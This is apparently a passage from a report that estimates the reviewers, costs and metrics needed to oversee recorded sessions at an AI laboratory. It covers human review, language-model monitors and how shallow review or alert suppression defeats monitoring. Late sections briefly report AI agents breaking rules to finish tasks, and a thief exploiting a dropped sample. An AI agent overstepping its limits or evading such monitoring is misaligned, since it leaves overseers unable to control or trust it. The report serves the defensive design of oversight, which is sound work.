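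A low score doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because people often agree less about rare things. When the screeners in the 2022 study rated X-ray images, a similar measure was 0.94 for clutter, which many bags have, but 0.04 for distorted items, which hardly anyone reported. The 12 sessions that A and B disagree about are more useful than the score because the reviewers can discuss what each noticed.

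The table also allows a rough estimate of how many breaches both reviewers missed. Suppose further checks confirm that all 16 sessions escalated by either reviewer contained real breaches, mostly careless ones. B found 4 of A's 10, so B seems to find about 40% of breaches. Since B found 10 in total, there were probably about 25, of which both reviewers missed nine. This assumes that they tend to miss different things. If both skip long outputs, the true number is higher, and if both accept every approval form without reading it, they may agree perfectly while missing the same breaches.

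### Measures that shallow work can satisfy

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue through three quantities:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of harmless alerts that the analyst calls malicious |
| Uninvestigated rate | Share of all alerts on which nobody has made a decision |
| Decision quality degradation | Accuracy at the start of a shift minus accuracy at a later time |

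In their account, fatigue begins when at least one of these exceeds a limit that each organisation sets for itself. (Their false positive rate describes the analyst's verdicts, whereas the example lab's 1% describes the software's flags.)

A reviewer who marked every alert harmless without opening it would score well on all three measures: she would have no false positives, leave no alert undecided, and stay above 99% accuracy all day. Her accuracy would be that high because fewer than one flagged session in a hundred contains misuse, even if the lab has 15 bad sessions a year. She would also meet any target for "alerts closed", probably faster than reviewers who open each alert.

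Few people would go that far, but Ndichu and colleagues describe milder versions, such as skimming alerts by severity and relying too heavily on the score a tool assigns. A target for closed alerts rewards both habits. The lab needs measures that are harder to satisfy this way:

| Measure | What to count | How shallow work could still improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts never examined | Alerts whose recording nobody opened, including suppressed alerts | Opening recordings and closing them at once |
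| Delay from session to verdict | Time since the session ended, including unfinished cases | Accepting the first explanation |
| Change over a shift | Planted sessions found early and late in the day | Missing just as many early as late |
| Verdicts with a checked reason | Verdicts whose stated reason a second person can confirm | Citing a real approval for a different copy |
| Planted sessions found | Share found, and how hard they were | Escalating almost everything |

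No single row is enough, but a reviewer would struggle to do well on all of them without examining sessions properly. Escalating everything, for example, would raise the false positive rate.

The first row has to include suppressed alerts, as the U.S. Bank case shows. Under one of the bank's rules, once an account had triggered an alert, the same kind of query could not trigger another on it for 90 days, however suspicious the account looked. A limited review in 2013 found that the rule had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating. FinCEN also reports that in a review of wire transfers, more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts and the bank had examined fewer than 100 of them.

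The median delay can also mislead. If reviewers settle 27 of the week's 30 sessions within a day and leave the three hardest open for six weeks, the median is still no more than a day. The lab should also track the age of its oldest open case.

Changes in reviewers' performance over a shift are the hardest to measure. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of planted images in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, at first by only 2%. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, but little is known about how their performance changes over time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The lab has far less data than an airport, so if its reviewers found 22 of 25 planted sessions in the morning and 18 of 25 in the afternoon, the difference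 could easily be chance.

The share of verdicts with a checked reason is quicker to measure, because every session provides data. Each month a second person could draw 20 verdicts, look up the approval or storage record each one cites, and check whether that record covers what the researcher did.

### Who reviews the reviewers?

Staff who test their own operation tend to report better results than outside testers do. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, describes covert tests that local Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff ran at airports. When a contractor repeated the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and staff at seven of ten airports had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after TSA discussed the results with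 local managers. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that TSA was moving the tests from its operations office to its inspection office, partly to make the data more valid.

U.S. Bank's regulator told it to have someone independent check the monitoring software. The employee who managed the software wrote the assessment himself and had a colleague sign it, assuring the colleague that he was not actually validating anything. The chief compliance officer also removed references to the alert caps from a presentation that staff had prepared for the chief executive.

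To avoid this, the lab's reviewers should not report to the head of research, who has models to finish and may see their questions as a nuisance. Whoever plants the sessions and calculates the results should not manage the reviewers either. The results should go unedited to someone with the power to act on them, such as a board committee.

Reviews would be worse if reviewers were completely separated from researchers, because reviewers often need an expert to explain why somebody would copy a checkpoint. They could ask a researcher from another team for the facts and still reach the verdict themselves. They also need permission to open any session without asking the recorded person's manager.

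System administrators are harder to review, since they may be able to delete a recording or exempt their own accounts from scoring. The lab can store recordings on a system that a separate group runs, and have reviewers outside both groups examine the administrators' sessions. It should also compare the number of sessions in its login records with the number of recordings. If there were 3,000 sessions last week and only 2,990 recordings, somebody has to explain the missing ten. The same administrators must not be able to change the login records, or they could remove the evidence from both places.

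Reviewers have privileged access too, because the recordings may show unreleased code and results. A reviewer could copy what she sees or clear a friend's session. The lab should therefore record reviewers' sessions, assign cases at random so that reviewers can't choose whose work they judge, and have an outside auditor examine a sample of both reviewers' and researchers' sessions. Because there are few reviewers, the auditor can examine a much larger share of their sessions than of the researchers'.

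The auditor should also check that the tests are still running. In 2013 nearly 14% of US airports submitted no results from planted images. TSA officials said the function that inserts the images had been off for long periods on some new X-ray machines because of software problems, and the agency had no process to check whether every airport had sent its results.

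## How many people would meaningful review take at an AI laboratory?

Testing reviewers takes staff time on top of the reviewing itself. A lab can estimate how many reviewers it needs from four numbers:

reviewers = (sessions a week × share reviewed × hours per review) / hours a week each reviewer can spend reviewing

Few people could examine recordings for a whole 40-hour week, so these sums allow 25 hours and leave 15 for meetings, training, handovers and breaks. For the example lab, with 3,000 one-hour sessions a week, the formula gives:

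| What people review | Sessions a week | Hours each | Reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every recording, at normal speed | 3,000 | 1 | 120 |
| Every recording, at four times normal speed | 3,000 | 0.25 | 30 |
| A random 2% | 60 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Alerts on 1% of sessions | 30 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Alerts on 5% of sessions | 150 | 0.5 | 3 |

Watching every session at normal speed would take two reviewers for every five researchers. Sampling and alert-led review are affordable, but both miss things. A 2% sample will nearly always miss a single theft, and reviewers who only follow up alerts never see anything the software didn't flag.

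### Which inputs has anyone measured?

A real lab can count its sessions and choose what share to review. It is harder to determine how long each review takes and how many hours each reviewer has available. The best published figures for both come from security operations centres and are mostly estimates.

*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security operations, found no standard way to measure analysts' effort. Most industry figures measure the time from an alert to a response, which includes time when nobody is working on it. So the model uses estimates of 10 minutes of work for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one, which senior practitioners checked were representative. The half hour in the lab's table matches the figure for a medium-severity alert.

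This estimate could easily be too low. SOC operators consulted for *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) estimated that a first-line analyst spends about 10 minutes on each alert, and a more experienced colleague up to two hours. If half of all alerts need the extra two hours, the average is 70 minutes. The lab would then need 1.4 reviewers instead of 0.6 if 1% of its sessions raise alerts, and 7 instead of 3 if 5% do.

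The 25 hours may be slightly high. *Ask Me Anything* (2017), a paper about a chat assistant for security staff, estimates that analysts spend half their time on alert triage, or 20 hours of a 40-hour week. At 20 hours, every reviewer count in the table rises by a quarter, and watching everything takes 150 people.

Playback at four times normal speed probably saves much less than the table suggests, because it doesn't shorten the time spent writing notes. *From Hype to ROI* assigns 30% of the work on an alert to documentation, which is nine minutes of a half-hour review. If each recording also needs nine minutes of notes, the lab needs 48 reviewers instead of 30. Faster playback would also show a two-second command for only half a second.

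### Paying a model to read every session

Suppose instead that a language model reads the text logs of all 3,000 sessions and escalates 1% of them. People spend half an hour on each escalation. They also read 30 randomly chosen cleared sessions in full, with the model's verdict hidden, and spend five hours a week on planted sessions and blind second reviews.

| Task | Hours a week |
|---|---:|
| 30 escalations | 15 |
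| 30 cleared sessions | 30 |
| Checks on the reviewers | 5 |
| Total | 50 |

That is enough work for two reviewers, and more than half of it is the random sample.

Developers charge for models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. At roughly four characters per token, a 200-kilobyte log is about 50,000 tokens. Allow another 10,000 for instructions and project records, and 2,000 for the model's reasoning and report. The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, as listed in late 2026:

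| Model | Input | Output | Cost per session | Cost of 150,000 sessions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.7 cents | $1,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 14 cents | $21,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | 28 cents | $42,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 56 cents | $84,000 |

The number of tokens is a guess, and Anthropic warns that its newer models split the same text into about 30% more tokens than its older ones did. With 30% more tokens, the bottom row rises to about $109,000. A lab that can wait for the results pays less. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* advertises half price for requests processed in batches, and OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background requests that it may take up to eight hours to complete. Either would suit review the next day. (A laboratory running its own model would pay for computing time instead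 of these list prices.)

A model that investigates costs more than one that reads the log once. If Fable 5.2 goes through the same log ten times while looking up approvals, and writes 2,000 tokens each time, the total is about $1.50 a session, or roughly $225,000 a year. Most of the extra cost is for writing, because Anthropic charges only a fortieth of the normal input price for text the model has recently read.

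Having Haiku read everything and Fable read only the most suspicious tenth would cost about $9,500 a year instead of $84,000. But Fable would never review a theft that Haiku had cleared, and the saving is less than half the cost of one reviewer. At this volume, the lab should probably pay to have Fable, the better model, read everything.

The number of reviewers depends much more on how often the model escalates. If it wrongly flagged sessions as often as Amazon's agent flagged harmless cases in its test, people would receive 798 flagged sessions a week, and the lab would need 16 reviewers for escalations alone.

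Laboratories that monitor AI agents escalate far fewer sessions to people. OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of internal coding sessions by agents in about five months and escalated roughly 1,000, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. That is about 45 a week, and no more than one session in 10,000. Many of these escalations came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. Anthropic's figure is similar, at about 50 a week. At half an hour each, either company would need about one reviewer for them, though some cases must take far longer.

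Such a low rate keeps the team small, but it could also mean that the monitor is missing sessions it should flag. The example lab therefore spends 30 hours a week reviewing sessions the model has cleared.

### What the reviewers cost

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives a median US wage of $129,180 for the occupation in May 2025. Employers also pay for insurance, pensions and payroll taxes. The bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) puts the cost of a full-time private-sector worker at $54.00 per hour worked, of which $36.97 is wages and $4.40 is paid leave.

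It would be easy to divide 54.00 by 36.97 and add 46% to the salary, but an annual salary already includes pay for days off. Dividing by wages and leave together adds about 31%, so an analyst on the median wage costs about $169,000 a year. (The 31% is an average for all kinds of full-time work, and may be wrong for well-paid technical staff.)

| Design | Reviewers | Staff cost a year | Model cost a year |
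|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every recording, at normal speed | 120 | $20.3 million | – |
| Every recording, at four times normal speed | 30 | $5.1 million | – |
| A random 2% | 2.4 | $410,000 | – |
| Alerts on 1% of sessions | 0.6 | $100,000 | – |
| Alerts on 5% of sessions | 3 | $510,000 | – |
| A model reads everything, with human checks | 2 | $340,000 | $84,000 |

These figures assume that the reviewers never take a holiday or leave. Paid leave takes up about 11% of paid time in the employer-cost figures, so covering two reviewers' work takes 2.2 people. In the 2025 SANS survey, Crowley found that SOC staff most often stay three to five years. If reviewers stay for four years and the lab loses three months' work each time it replaces one, it needs 2.4 people. In practice, the lab would have to hire three, at a total cost of about $590,000 a year including the model.

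A reviewer who spends every week on harmless recordings may not stay four years. In the 2026 SANS survey, 26% of respondents said meaningful work best retains SOC staff, 24% chose career progression, and 14% chose money. A lab could have its reviewers split their time between session review and other security work, but it would then need more reviewers to cover the same hours.

A lab may find it harder to get approval for the third person than for the model. Security executives told Crowley that their biggest constraints are headcount limits, hiring freezes and competition for experienced staff, and that technology budgets move faster. A lab with these constraints might buy the model without hiring the people to check the sessions it clears.

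#### Reviewers who understand the research

The review team needs a specialist who knows why a researcher might copy a checkpoint. The median wage for computer and information research scientists is $140,300, about 9% more than for security analysts, but AI laboratories probably pay their researchers far more than that. The best-paid tenth of security analysts, who earn more than $199,850, may be a better guide. At that salary, the specialist would cost about $261,000 a year with benefits.

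Not every reviewer needs to be a specialist. *From Hype to ROI* assigns the most senior analysts 30% of the work on high-severity alerts and none on other alerts. One specialist and two ordinary analysts would cost the example lab about $680,000 a year including the model, or roughly $2,300 per researcher. Asking researchers from other teams to review sessions instead would take time away from their research.

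#### Nights and weekends

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or 4.7 allowing for leave. The lab would have to hire five people, at a total of about $845,000 a year, and they would have only 15 hours of escalations a week to handle between them.

Overnight review makes sense only if the person on duty at 3 a.m. can do something useful, such as stopping a transfer before it finishes. Crowley notes that many organisations hand their night-time monitoring to an outside firm, but an AI laboratory might not want outsiders reading recordings of its unreleased work. Its existing security team could instead suspend a suspicious transfer overnight and leave the full review for the morning. The night staff would then need to see the alert and the transfer's destination, but not the researcher's code.

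### Three reviewers beside a typical security team

The most common answer on SOC staffing in the 2025 SANS survey is ten full-time employees, though large multinational companies can have hundreds. Watching every recording at the example lab would therefore take a team twelve times the usual size, while three reviewers would be a small team by comparison.

The number of reviewers looks less modest relative to the number of people they watch. The supercomputing centre had one security employee for every 1,900 users, while the lab would have one reviewer for every hundred researchers. Those reviewers would also do only a small part of a SOC's job. A SOC team of ten already has to monitor networks and investigate incidents, and 50 hours of session review would take a fifth of its productive time.

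A large laboratory could probably find three people to review sessions. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, according to the source in AsiaOne's article. Building secure systems is different work from reviewing sessions, however.

### Which assumption matters most?

Doubling the number of escalations has the same effect as doubling the time each one takes. But some inputs are much more uncertain than others. This table changes one at a time in the design with two reviewers:

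| Input | Low value | Reviewers | High value | Reviewers |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Share of sessions escalated | 0.1% | 1.5 | 26.6% | 17.4 |
| Time per escalation | 10 minutes | 1.6 | 2 hours | 3.8 |
| Cleared sessions read each week | 10 | 1.2 | 60 | 3.2 |
| Productive hours a week | 30 | 1.7 | 20 | 2.5 |

The share of sessions the model escalates affects the number of reviewers needed far more than any other number in the calculation. It is also the least certain, so a lab should measure it by running the model on a few weeks of old recordings before deciding how many people to hire. The lab could also time its first hundred reviews.

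#### When the queue outgrows the team

The formula uses a weekly average, so a team sized for an average week falls behind in a busy one. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and cases arriving at random, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average length of a review, where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. If reviews average half an hour, the average wait rises from two working hours when she is busy 80% of the time to nine and a half at 95%.

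*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, uses a team of six analysts who are busy about 80% of the time, and can also run with three. Some alerts expire before anyone gets to them, because a bank has only a short time to act. The simulator's review times are also assumed, for lack of a public source, so a laboratory can't use it to decide how many people to hire. But the 80% target is a sensible precaution, and with it the lab's 50 hours of work would need two and a half reviewers.

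If a large new project tripled the lab's escalations to 90 a week for a month, the weekly work would rise from 50 hours to 80. Three reviewers, who have 75 hours a week, would end the month 20 hours behind and catch up within a week. Two reviewers would be 120 hours behind and never catch up, because an ordinary week already takes all their time.

The two reviewers are 30 hours short, which is exactly the time the random sample takes, so they could just keep up by dropping it. But a thief who knew they did this could wait for a busy month, when nobody would read a session the model had cleared. Managers would still be tempted to drop the sample, because every alert would be answered and nobody outside the team would notice. The lab should set a minimum sample that a backlog cannot reduce, and let some low-risk escalations wait instead.

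#### If AI agents multiply the sessions

AI agents could increase the number of sessions much faster than a lab can hire reviewers. If the number grew tenfold, to 30,000 a week, watching every recording at normal speed would take 1,200 people, and watching a 2% sample would take 24.

The design with the model scales better. The cost of having the most expensive models read the sessions rises to $840,000 a year, and reviewers spend 150 hours a week on 300 escalations. The random sample can stay at 30 sessions, because the upper limit that a clean sample puts on the rate of misuse depends almost entirely on the sample's size, though the chance that the sample includes one particular theft falls tenfold. The lab would then need 7.4 reviewers before allowing for leave. To manage with three, it would have to cut the share of sessions escalated from 1% to under 0.3%.

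Tenfold growth may be a cautious assumption. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each doing part of a job. If every subagent's work counts as a session, three researchers who each start one such job could produce more sessions than the whole lab does in a week. It would make more sense to treat everything that follows from one request as a single case, as long as the model reads all of it.

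OpenAI's monitor reads at least 450,000 agent sessions a week, if "tens of millions" means at least ten million. If it had escalated 1% of them, reviewers would have received 4,500 a week, enough work for 90 people. If the sessions were as long as the example lab's, reading them all with Fable 5.2 would cost about $12.6 million a year, compared with about $160,000 with Haiku 5.5. A company of that size would therefore save millions by having a cheap model read everything first, whereas the example lab would save too little to justify the risk.

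Reviewers of agents' sessions would also look for something slightly different. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's main practical problem is agents that try too hard to finish a task and break rules on the way. Practice on such cases would probably do little to help reviewers recognise a researcher stealing model weights.

### The researchers' time, and ways to save it

Reviewers' questions take up researchers' time. If half of the 30 weekly escalations lead to a question that takes a researcher 20 minutes to answer, researchers spend a total of five hours a week answering questions, or one minute per researcher. At 798 escalations a week, they would spend 133 hours, the working time of more than three people. Researchers would probably complain well before escalations reached that number, and reviewers might stop asking questions.

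Requiring people to state the purpose of their work can reduce the number of questions, but typing a reason at the start of every session takes perhaps 30 seconds, or 25 hours a week across 3,000 sessions. If the reasons halved both the time per escalation and the number of questions, reviewers would save 7.5 hours a week and researchers would save 2.5, leaving the lab with a net loss of 15 hours. If researchers had to give a reason only when they copied weights, say 300 times a week, they would spend 2.5 hours typing and the lab might keep most of the savings.

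Reducing the number of interactive sessions, in which a researcher types commands directly on a system that holds the weights, can create more review work than it removes. If the lab turned half of them into scripts that a colleague approves in advance and that can open only the files they name, escalations would fall by half, saving 7.5 hours a week. But colleagues would have to read 1,500 scripts, which would take 50 hours at two minutes each. The change saves time overall only if researchers already check each other's code, or if many of the scripts are repeats that need approval once. Scripts would also make the weights harder to steal, because a script that can write only to an approved location cannot send them anywhere else.

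Searchable text logs save the most reviewing time. If a reviewer can read a cleared session in 20 minutes instead of watching it for an hour, the random sample takes 10 hours a week instead of 30, and the design needs 1.2 reviewers instead of 2. If people also state their reasons for copying, it needs 0.9.

The lab should still keep two or three reviewers rather than one. A single reviewer would have nobody to give a blind second opinion or to review her own sessions, and the recordings would go unread while she was on holiday. The lab should use the hours it saves to read more of the sessions that the model has cleared.
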